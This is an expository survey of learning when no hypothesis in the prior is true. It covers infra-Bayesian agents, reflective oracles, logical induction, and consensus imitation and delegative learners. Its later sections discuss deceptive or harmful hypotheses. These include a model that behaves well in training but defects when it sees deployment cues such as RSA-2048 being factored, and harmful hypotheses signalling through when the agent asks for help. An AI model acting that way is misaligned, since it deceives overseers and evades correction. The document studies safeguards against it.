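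The infra-Bayesian agent in this experiment keeps playing the second machine even if the first pays more for a long time. It has only one law, which always permits the first machine to become worse, so it has nothing to learn. An agent with more laws, including one under which the first machine pays at least 0.6, could take advantage of the first machine's higher payoffs.

They also tested a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1, and an opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the opaque box is best if the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, and taking both is best below that. The agent chose the optimal policy at each accuracy they tested. It already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so this tested its decision rule and not its ability to learn.

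The last experiment does involve learning, because the agent doesn't know which of two machines pays more often. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the machine that pays more often sometimes also gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which machine this is, but assumes the worst about whether the world is risky. The baselines are Bayesian agents that either maximise expected reward greedily or use Thompson sampling. Regret is measured against the best policy for the true world.

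| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
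| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than Bayesian agents whose prior was badly wrong, but no better than a greedy one whose prior was right. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to very high regret. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds, in which always playing the worse machine in a safe world gives a regret of 40. The agent's median of 39.6 means it played the worse machine in 99 of the 100 rounds, while choosing at random would have given a regret of about 20. Once the agent learns which machine pays more often, it plans for the worst case, in which that machine is the dangerous one, so it plays the other and gathers almost no evidence that the world is safe.

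The Bayesian agents with the wrong prior still gave the true kind of world a probability of 1%, so this experiment tests the effect of a bad prior weight. It does not test what happens when every complete description in the agent's class is false, which was the original reason for using laws. The implementation also handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and Aryal and colleagues note that its regret still grows linearly. They say work on multi-step tasks is under way.

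## Can a prior contain a world that includes the agent and others like it?

Adding hypotheses to a prior may not make it include the true environment if that environment contains the agent, or other agents that reason as it does. The new hypotheses change the agent's beliefs and therefore its behaviour, which changes which hypothesis is true. For some classes of hypotheses, no prior can give positive weight to the behaviour of the agents that use it. Theorists avoid this contradiction by letting agents randomise where making a definite prediction would cause it to be false, or by using a standard for beliefs that doesn't require the prior to contain a true hypothesis.

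### Doing the opposite of the prediction

Suppose an agent chooses between heads and tails, and one of its hypotheses is a program that predicts its choice exactly. If the agent can run this program before it chooses, it can make the prediction wrong by picking the other side. A faster computer doesn't help, because the agent can still do the opposite of any prediction it computes.

An agent may never act because it is trying to find the best reply to another agent. In the game of *matching pennies*, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 if the sides agree, and the mismatcher wins 1 if they differ. Suppose each player has the other's program and decides by running it and choosing the best reply. The matcher's program runs the mismatcher's, which runs the matcher's, and so on, so neither ever produces a move. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable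 Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes this regress as the obstacle for players who reason about each other.

The problem remains even if both players receive correct predictions without simulation. The matcher would then copy the mismatcher's move, and the mismatcher would play the opposite of the matcher's. No pair of definite moves satisfies both conditions. Putnam showed that for any computable predictor, some computable sequence defeats it, and here an opponent produces such a sequence by trying to win.

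### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players can learn to play an approximate equilibrium. As Wyeth and colleagues set it out, the theorem assumes the following:

- The players repeat the same game forever, and each round's payoffs depend only on that round's actions.
- Each player sees everyone's actions and knows its own payoffs.
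- Each player treats the others' strategies as independent of one another and plays a best response to its beliefs.
- Every event with positive probability under the actual strategies also has positive probability under each player's beliefs. Positive prior weight on the others' actual strategies is enough for this.

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then implies that each player's predictions merge with the truth, so its strategy becomes a best response to nearly correct beliefs. For any ε above zero, play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume the others are rational.

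The last assumption is the hard one to meet, because each player's strategy is a best response to a prior over the others' strategies. It does hold in a small example where two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each considers only strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. One defection ends cooperation for good, so a player only has to decide when to start defecting, and its best response is in the class whatever its prior. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may be a strategy outside the class.

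*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing strategy may not help. If player 2 adds player 1's actual strategy to its hypotheses, player 2's best response may change to one that player 1 hasn't considered. If player 1 then adds that response, player 1's strategy may change too, and so on. The class of strategies therefore has to include, from the start, the best responses to priors over that class. The class of all strategies does, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive weight.

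### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that, for many repeated games, no class of strategies can have all of these properties:

- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- The class is closed under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the randomised one gives more than some fixed probability.
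- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The result applies when a game meets two conditions. First, no action is at least as good as all the others whatever the opponent does. Second, the most a player can guarantee with a single action is less than the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to. Matching pennies meets both conditions.

If the matcher's strategy is deterministic, the class also contains the strategy that always shows the opposite side to the matcher's. If the mismatcher uses that strategy, the matcher must learn to predict it and start winning. But the matcher never wins, because the two sides differ in every round. The condition on randomised strategies extends the argument to a matcher that randomises.

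Dean Foster and Peyton Young's 2001 result depends on a different condition, that the payoffs include a small random shift drawn from a continuous distribution. In matching pennies, each player has to randomise in equilibrium, but a player that maximises its expected payoff randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. After the random shift, an exact tie has probability zero, so the players don't randomise. If they could predict each other, one of them would exploit the other's deterministic play. With probability 1, they neither learn to predict each other nor converge to an equilibrium.

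### An oracle that can answer at random

Leike and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem with a *reflective oracle*, the idealised device that Kusum later used for prediction. It answers queries about whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above p. The program may flip coins and query the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. It also has some freedom in how it answers if the program might never produce an output.

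A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer. But if it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

The solution then has three steps:

1. **Turn programs into hypotheses.** By querying the oracle with different values of p, an agent can find the probability of each output as precisely as it likes. If a program sometimes fails to halt, the oracle's answers determine how to share out the missing probability. Every program therefore gives a proper hypothesis.
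2. **Put the mixture in the class.** A program with access to the oracle can generate the Bayesian mixture of all these hypotheses, so the mixture is itself one of them.
3. **Put the best policy in the class.** Suppose two actions have expected values V and W, both between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V − W + 1)/2 and asks whether this is above 1/2. For values of 0.7 and 0.4 the probability is 0.65, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes the first action. In a tie the oracle may choose at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.

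The class therefore contains Bayes-optimal policies for priors over itself. Each agent can give positive weight to a world that contains other agents as powerful as it is.

In matching pennies, suppose each player knows the other's program and uses the oracle to find its best reply. If the matcher showed heads with probability 0.6, the mismatcher would always show tails. The matcher would then always show tails too, which contradicts the 0.6. The only consistent solution is for both to show heads with probability 1/2. Both are then indifferent between heads and tails, and the oracle's random answers determine which side each shows.

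Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to this class because some of its randomised strategies have no suitable deterministic substitute. For example, the class contains a strategy that in each round n does the opposite of the nth program on a list. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on that list, so each one has a round in which it takes an action that the example strategy never takes in that round. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because the class of games is countable and shifting payoffs by arbitrary real numbers would produce games outside it. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle's answers about programs that don't halt aren't fixed, and can make the values of two actions exactly equal.

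### Known and unknown games

Wyeth and colleagues use this class to prove that Bayesian players satisfy the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem in any computable repeated game whose rules they know. They say the 2016 paper suggested this result but did not fully prove it.

A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know the game. In a matching pennies example from Leike and colleagues, the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two-thirds of the rounds. Each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But both have dogmatic priors, under which any change of strategy probably leads to zero reward forever, so neither changes.

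Thompson sampling avoids this failure because it explores enough. Thompson samplers with a suitable prior over the class are themselves in the class, so they can have a grain of truth about each other. In any computable game, the probability that each sampler's strategy is within ε of a best response converges to 1, even if the samplers don't initially know that there are other players.

The guarantee covers only situations that arise, because an agent doesn't learn how the others would have responded to moves it never makes. It also doesn't imply a good outcome for the group. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that two Thompson samplers won't necessarily learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

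### The price of the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that a program can approximate one by producing guesses that converge to it. At stage k, the program chooses answers to the first k queries, as probabilities in steps of 2^(−k). It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks for contradictions. If it can't extend its current answers without a contradiction, it backtracks and revises them. It revises each answer only finitely often, but it can never determine whether a revision was the last, so an agent that relies on the current guesses doesn't know how accurate they are. The search space is also large, with about 10^30 possible tables of answers at stage 10, although the program considers only those that extend its earlier ones.

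The theorems also require all the agents to use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can give different answers where the definition doesn't determine one. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general, but suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent that is part of the world can also be uncertain about its own future actions. In *Self-AIXI*, a variant of AIXI that Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, the agent predicts its future actions from its past behaviour instead of planning them, and picks the current action that looks best given those predictions. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's policy belonged to its own hypothesis class, but did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct one.

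Meulemans and colleagues developed this idea further in November 2025. Their agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself, so each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents.

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once with a near-copy of itself. As in the earlier game, each player loses 0.25 if both cooperate and 0.75 if both defect; otherwise the defector loses 0 and the cooperator loses 1. If the agent thinks the copy will make the same choice with probability q, it expects to lose 1 − 0.75q by cooperating and 0.75q by defecting, so cooperating has the lower expected loss if q is above 2/3. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning. They argue that the agent's choice doesn't affect the copy's, and that defecting is better whichever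 choice the copy makes.

A prior that favours short programs makes such resemblance more plausible, because a program can describe an agent once and use the description twice. If an agent takes 100 bits to describe and a second copy adds only 10, a universe with two copies has 2^90 times the weight of any particular universe with two unrelated agents. This doesn't make resemblance likely, because there are many more universes with unrelated agents.

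The paper's main convergence theorem assumes a grain of truth, which here means each agent's prior gives weight to the actual universe, including the agent's own policy. The agents then converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. An objective equilibrium requires further conditions.

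To meet the grain of truth assumption, Meulemans and colleagues define a *Reflective Universal Inductor*, a predictor whose hypotheses include all computable universes as well as universes containing agents that use the same inductor. They prove that it exists and present it as an alternative to a reflective oracle. It lets agents of this kind predict each other without contradiction, but the theorem's guarantee still requires the actual universe to belong to this larger class, which means that some program with access to the inductor could generate it.

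### Uncertainty about what follows from what one knows

The same problem arises in mathematics, where there are no other players. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent agent that is certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the term *logical uncertainty* for uncertainty about such facts, which an agent can resolve by thinking more but not by observing more of the world.

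No computable assignment of probabilities can give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. Suppose some program P did so. Then P could serve as the predictor for an agent, the program D, that does the opposite of what P predicts. D uses P to find the probability of the sentence "D outputs 1", then outputs 0 if this probability is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. D always finishes, so arithmetic can prove what it outputs. If D outputs 1, the sentence is a theorem, but P gave it at most 1/2. If D outputs 0, the sentence is refutable, but P gave it more than 1/2.

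An agent could instead start with a computable prior over ways of assigning truth values to all sentences, and condition on each theorem when someone proves it. But an extension of the same argument shows that any such prior gives probability zero to all the theorems being true together. The prior is therefore misspecified, and its probability for an undecided sentence need not converge.

For example, suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses about a sentence that is never proved or refuted. In one, the sentence is true and each question on a list has the answer yes with probability 3/4; in the other, it is false and that probability is 1/4. If the proved answers come in alternating blocks of yeses and noes, each twice as long as the last, the agent's odds on the sentence swing back and forth forever, as they did for the coin with doubling blocks.

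### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues replace Bayesian updating with a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the price at which the agent will buy or sell shares is its probability for the sentence. A slow process publishes theorems day by day. A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling that may use the whole history of prices. It is efficiently computable if a program can work out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

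We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that is logically consistent, in a basic sense, with the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

This rules out the endless swings in the last example. If the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and then rising above 60, a trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, earning at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. Its profits would be unlimited, so the price must converge. Similar arguments show that in the limit the prices are coherent probabilities, with every theorem given probability 1.

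Prices can also become accurate before the claims are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, and there is no general proof that it always does so. The claim that its nth output will be 0, 1 or 2 is easy to write down but may take a very long time to check. The price of this claim on day n still converges to 1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could profit by repeatedly buying these underpriced claims and waiting for the proofs.

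The market must also price sentences about its own prices, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy; otherwise it is false and they should sell. The criterion therefore considers only traders whose orders change continuously with the price. If such a trader buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between. Continuity serves the same purpose here as random answers do for a reflective oracle.

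The algorithm that meets the criterion combines all efficiently computable traders into one. For every whole number b, it includes a version of each trader whose losses are limited to a budget of b dollars, and it gives that version of trader number k a weight of 2^(−k−b). It then sets prices so that the combined trader can gain at most $1. If one trader made unlimited profits, the combined trader would too, because the budgets limit what the others can lose.

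The class need not contain a true hypothesis about mathematics as a whole, or any hypothesis that broad. A trader can use only the rule that a sentence and its double negation should have the same price, and that is enough to make the market's prices follow it. Similarly, a law in infra-Bayesianism can describe part of an environment and leave the rest unspecified.

### No useful rates and no theory of action

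These guarantees mostly concern the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence bounds are poor and the algorithm impractical. The construction shows roughly how poor the bounds are. The combined trader gains at most $1, and the weighted losses of all the budgeted traders add up to at most $2. Trader number k with a budget of b can therefore gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader number 10 with a budget of $1, this is $6,144, enough for 30,720 price swings of 20 cents each. A trader whose program is 20 bits long might be around the millionth on the list, so its bound would have more than 300,000 digits. The bound also doesn't limit how long each swing takes. By contrast, a Bayesian predictor's regret relative to a 20-bit hypothesis is at most 13.9 nats.

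Some limits apply to every computable method. For example, no such method can both have coherent beliefs in the limit and become certain of every general claim about numbers once it has checked all the instances.

Logical induction also isn't a method for making decisions, since it doesn't evaluate actions or determine which questions are worth thinking about. An agent choosing between heads and tails has to consider what would happen if it chose each. If its program is deterministic and chooses heads, then "the agent chooses tails" can be disproved, and in ordinary logic anything follows from it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's treatment of such questions as interesting but unclear. A bet on what would happen if the agent chose tails is also hard to settle, because the agent never does. Its beliefs about tails can therefore stay wrong, like those of an agent that never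 tries the better slot machine.

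## What happens to safety proofs that assume the truth is in the prior?

Some proposals for safe AI systems come with a proof that the system will probably avoid any disaster its human supervisor would have avoided. The system keeps the several most probable hypotheses about what the supervisor would do, and acts on its own only when they all predict the same action. If one of them is true, they can't all predict a disastrous action that the supervisor would avoid. If none is true, the protection depends on whether at least one hypothesis that doesn't predict disastrous actions remains among the most probable.

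### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an agent that learns to act like a human demonstrator. Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the environment restarts after each episode, so no mistake was permanent. Here it never restarts. Each hypothesis is a candidate policy for the demonstrator. In every round the agent does the following:

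1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight. A hypothesis belongs to the leading set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives to the demonstrator choosing it, and takes the action with that probability.
3. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose, and updates the posterior on the answer.

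Suppose one leading hypothesis assigns probability 0.6 to a driver braking and another assigns 0.7. The agent brakes with probability 0.6, drives on with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.1. If a third leading hypothesis assigned probability 1 to driving on, the agent would never brake without asking, and it would ask with probability 0.7.

While the true hypothesis is in the leading set, the agent never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never does anything on its own that the demonstrator would never do.

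In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post about the result, Cohen presents the algorithm as a theoretical answer to the danger that a learning process selects a model with goals of its own. For example, a hypothesis might describe an agent that predicts the demonstrator perfectly until a false prediction would do great harm. A learner that relied on this hypothesis alone would then do that harm, but the consensus learner would ask the demonstrator, because the true hypothesis would give a different prediction. Cohen adds that the imitator avoids the usual problem of having to model a world that contains itself, because it only has to model the demonstrator and can be bigger than the demonstrator.

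### How the bounds depend on the prior

If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, it stays in the leading set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. This follows from the supermartingale argument for true hypotheses. For example, if w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, the chance that the truth's posterior weight ever falls to 0.0001 is at most 1%.

A smaller α makes the agent safer but means that it asks more often. With K possible actions, the expected sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking, over all rounds, is at most

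K(24/w + 12)/α³.

The agent therefore asks less and less often, though it may never stop. With two actions and the numbers above, the bound is about 4.8 × 10^15. If α is always a hundredth of w, halving w multiplies the bound by about 16. For an agent that only predicts, halving the truth's prior weight adds 0.693 nats to the bound on its total loss.

The algorithm can do much better than this in practice. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million hypotheses about her and α = 10^(−14). In 20 runs of 32,768 rounds, the imitator queried her about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. With equal prior weights, the theoretical bound is about 10^50. The true policy was one of the hypotheses, so the simulation didn't test what happens when it is missing.

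Their main theorem concerns events that the demonstrator would be very unlikely to cause. As long as the truth is in the leading set, an action's total probability, including the times when the agent asks, is at most 1 + θ times what it would be under the demonstrator, where θ is the probability that the agent asks. If the probabilities of asking never add up to more than 5 over all rounds, no event becomes more than e^5, or about 148, times as likely as under the demonstrator. But the proof limits only the expected sum of the cubes of these probabilities, so the result is far weaker. With the numbers above and 1,000 rounds, the bound on an event's probability falls below 1 only if the demonstrator would cause the event with probability less than about e^(−17,000,000). A commenter asked whether the imitator's risk of catastrophe could be kept within a small percentage of the demonstrator's.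 Cohen thought so but had no proof, and was 75% confident that the weakness lay in his proof technique and not in the algorithm.

The number of questions can't always be small. In the same discussion, the commenter described N hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, the same disastrous action looks best under every false hypothesis. On each of the others, only one false hypothesis differs from the rest. The agent can't tell these cases apart in advance, so it has to ask all N times, which is 1/w times if the hypotheses have equal weight. Cohen agreed, but expected a realistic agent to rule out many hypotheses with each of its early questions.

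Kosoy sketched an algorithm for which w matters less. It assumes that there are two actions, that hypotheses are deterministic, that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and that harmful hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε. The agent acts alone if the remaining hypotheses are unanimous or if one side outweighs the other by more than ε, so that the harmful ones can't have decided the outcome. Otherwise it asks. Each question eliminates about half the remaining weight until only about ε is left. After that, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the total number of questions is of order ln(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, that is about ten questions.

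The crucial quantity is then the ratio of harmful weight to true weight. The commenter offered no proof but saw a significant chance that the ratio was 2^100 or more, because a harmful program might describe the demonstrator slightly more compactly than the intended program does. Cohen's best guess, also without proof, was that the harmful program would be longer, because it has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it.

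### Training and deployment as draws from the same prior

Evan Hubinger, who coined the term *inner alignment*, doubted that the result would apply to deep learning, which usually produces one model and doesn't keep track of the next-best ones. Kosoy proposed training a network on synthetic environments drawn from a prior that favours simple ones. The network would get a small reward for accurate predictions and a penalty for giving any outcome far too much probability. Asking the user would bring neither a reward nor a penalty.

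Her safety argument relies on realizability in the Bayesian sense, which allows the real environment to be treated as one more draw from the prior. A network could not then behave well in training and badly in deployment, because it could not distinguish the two. If it ran in n synthetic environments without a failure, that would suggest a failure rate of order 1/n in deployment.

This rate is an average over the prior, so, as with Bayesian regret, we have to divide it by the real environment's prior probability to bound the rate in that environment. If that probability is 2^(−20), an average failure rate of one in a million guarantees nothing about the real environment, and a million training runs may well never include it.

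Hubinger replied that giving the true model positive prior probability doesn't help if a deceptive model has more and fits the training data equally well. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.01 and a deceptive one 0.02. If they make the same predictions throughout training, the odds stay at 2 to 1, and a learner that uses only its most probable model picks the deceptive one. The consensus learner would keep both and ask as soon as their predictions differed.

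This reply doesn't refute Kosoy's argument, which concerns how the environments are chosen. A model that fails in a typical environment would also fail during training. But a deceptive model could behave well in every sampled environment and wait for evidence that it had left training. Hubinger's example of such evidence was news that someone had factored RSA-2048, a number no one has yet been able to factor. Kosoy answered that her training data would contain nothing about the real world. When she stated the Bayesian definition of realizability, Hubinger agreed that this assumption was the difficulty and said he seriously questioned whether it could apply in practice.

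### When the harmless hypothesis has bad luck

In a separate exchange with Cohen, Demski asked what would happen to the consensus learner if no hypothesis were exactly true. Its safety would then depend on a harmless and reasonably accurate hypothesis staying in the leading set. A true hypothesis can lose posterior weight by chance, but it is unlikely ever to lose enough to drop out of that set. Demski saw no reason to expect the same of a hypothesis that is only reasonably accurate, because without a true hypothesis there may be no single best one, and the ranking can oscillate forever.

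He imagined an agent learning to imitate a woman called Sally, who has strong opinions about many small things that can't be inferred from one another. After a while, the leading hypotheses all predict her well in ordinary situations, but each is right by luck about a different small thing. A harmless hypothesis, Ted, is right about flowers, and a harmful one, Jerry, is right about butter. Butter then unexpectedly becomes very important to Sally. Ted loses so much probability that it is no longer among the leading hypotheses. Those that remain are all harmful, and they can all make the same disastrous prediction.

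This could happen quickly. Suppose Ted and Jerry start with equal weights, α is 0.0001, and Sally keeps making choices about butter that Jerry gives probability 0.9 and Ted gives 0.5. Each of her answers multiplies the odds for Jerry by 1.8, so Ted is no longer a leader after 16 answers. If Jerry is then the only leader, the agent never asks again. The posterior changes only when Sally answers, so Ted can't become a leader again, even if flowers become important later.

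Harmless hypotheses can drop out without any deception. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, and the agent has two hypotheses, one that heads has probability 1/4 and the other that it has probability 3/4. With equal prior weights and the same α, one hypothesis leaves the leading set as soon as the demonstrator's counts of heads and tails differ by nine. This is certain to happen, after 81 answers on average, and from then on the agent chooses one action three-quarters of the time. If one of the hypotheses had been true, it would have had at most a 0.02% chance of ever dropping out.

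### Cohen's replies

Cohen answered that a real agent has a finite lifetime, so some hypothesis will be the best at the end. He argued that a hypothesis rarely recovers from a vanishingly small weight, so the one that ends up best can't have fallen too low, and α can be set low enough to include it.

To make this a guarantee, he would have to prove that the winner is harmless and that there is a useful limit on how far it can fall behind. No such limit holds for arbitrary data. If a coin lands tails 500 times and then heads 501 times, the hypothesis that heads has probability 3/4 ends up ahead of the hypothesis that it has probability 1/4, but after the 500 tails the odds against it were 3^500 to 1. To keep it in the leading set, α would have to be below 3^(−500), and the bound on asking grows as 1/α³. With a larger α, the agent would have stopped asking long before the heads began.

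He also argued that bad luck should affect harmful and harmless hypotheses alike. If a harmful hypothesis is right about butter but wrong about flowers, an exhaustive search should also include a harmless one that is right and wrong about the same things. Demski found this a new way to think about the problem and asked for a more detailed argument.

The missing step is a proof that every harmful hypothesis likely to lead has a harmless counterpart with enough weight. The two would make the same predictions until the harmful one diverged, so the ratio of their weights would stay fixed until then, and bad luck in the data couldn't make the counterpart drop out. Such a proof could replace the realizability assumption, but the counterpart may have too little weight. For example, if its program is 14 bits longer than the harmful one's and the prior halves the weight with every bit, it has only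 0.00006 times the harmful one's weight, which is too little for the leading set when α is 0.0001.

Cohen's other reply was that a generally intelligent learner can come up with new hypotheses. If it has one that explains Sally's relationship to butter and another that explains her relationship to flowers, it can easily combine them. For this reply to work, he would have to show that the learner finds a harmless combination before the harmless hypotheses drop out, and gives it enough weight. Open-minded Bayesianism can limit how much weight existing hypotheses lose to new ones, but it doesn't determine which new ones the learner comes up with. Cohen acknowledged that he had no method that reliably includes harmless hypotheses among those it generates.

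Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses of their results are that they require a true hypothesis and a good choice of α. They think it plausible that the imitator will rarely cause certain bad events if the best approximation to the demonstrator rarely causes them, but they leave this for later research. In the discussion of the post, Kosoy said infra-Bayesianism should be able to handle demonstrators too complex to simulate exactly. Demski also thought infra-Bayesianism or logical induction could do better when the prior contains no true hypothesis, but he remained wary of consensus methods for other reasons.

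One of these was that harmful hypotheses can influence when the agent asks for help, so they could use the timing as a signal. Cohen replied that a hypothesis can trigger a question only by making a false prediction, after which it loses its weight. A single question at one of a million possible moments conveys about 20 bits, which he didn't think was dangerous.

The theorem about unlikely events also assumes that people and the environment respond to an action the same way whether the agent or the demonstrator chose it. Demski pointed out that a driver who usually leaves the car to an autopilot might be in the middle of a drink when they have to take over. Cohen suggested warning the driver a few moments earlier, so the agent would learn from someone already paying attention.

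### An advisor who avoids traps

An imitator learns to do what its demonstrator does, which may be far from optimal. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a regret bound relative to the optimal policy, even in environments with traps. In each round, the agent can act itself or delegate to an advisor and observe the advisor's action.

In the heaven and hell example, the agent can learn which way heaven is by delegating a single move, as long as the advisor never enters traps.

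The theorem covers finite sets of hypotheses, states and actions. Each hypothesis describes how the environment responds to actions and what policy the advisor follows, and one hypothesis must be right about both. Under every hypothesis, the advisor must always avoid traps and must take a long-run optimal action with at least some minimum probability in every state.

The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling in which the agent discards hypotheses whose posterior weight falls below a threshold η. The agent takes an action directly only if the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it normally delegates. If the true hypothesis remains, any action that passes this test avoids traps. With N equally likely hypotheses, the chance of discarding the true one is at most η(N − 1), which is 0.9% for ten hypotheses and η = 0.001.

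With suitable settings, making the agent's effective horizon 16 times longer halves the bound on its average regret and only doubles the order of the number of delegations. But the regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses N, as N^(3/2) up to logarithmic factors.

The guarantee fails if the true pair is missing, even when one hypothesis is right about the advisor. Suppose the advisor would never press a certain red button, because it leads to a trap. Hypothesis A correctly predicts this, but assigns a common harmless event a probability of 0.5 when the true value is 0.6. Hypothesis B has the right probability for that event, but wrongly predicts that the advisor sometimes presses the button and that pressing it is safe and profitable. If the event can occur in every round, the log-likelihood ratio of B to A grows by about 0.02 nats per round. With η = 0.01 and equal prior weights,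 the agent discards A after about 230 rounds. If the agent first reaches the button after that, it presses the button without asking the advisor.

If the data rule out every hypothesis, the algorithm has to divide by zero when it rescales the weights. Kosoy notes that its behaviour can then be arbitrary. This doesn't break her proof, because it can happen only if the agent has discarded the true hypothesis.

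The assumption that the advisor never enters a trap is also stricter than any the imitator needs. Cohen asked about a trap that the advisor enters with probability one in a billion, and Kosoy confirmed that her theorem then does not limit the agent's probability of entering it. The test only checks whether the advisor might take an action, not how often. She said the result extends to advisors who make mistakes with a small enough probability, and that she needs stronger assumptions than Cohen because her agent has to outperform its advisor.
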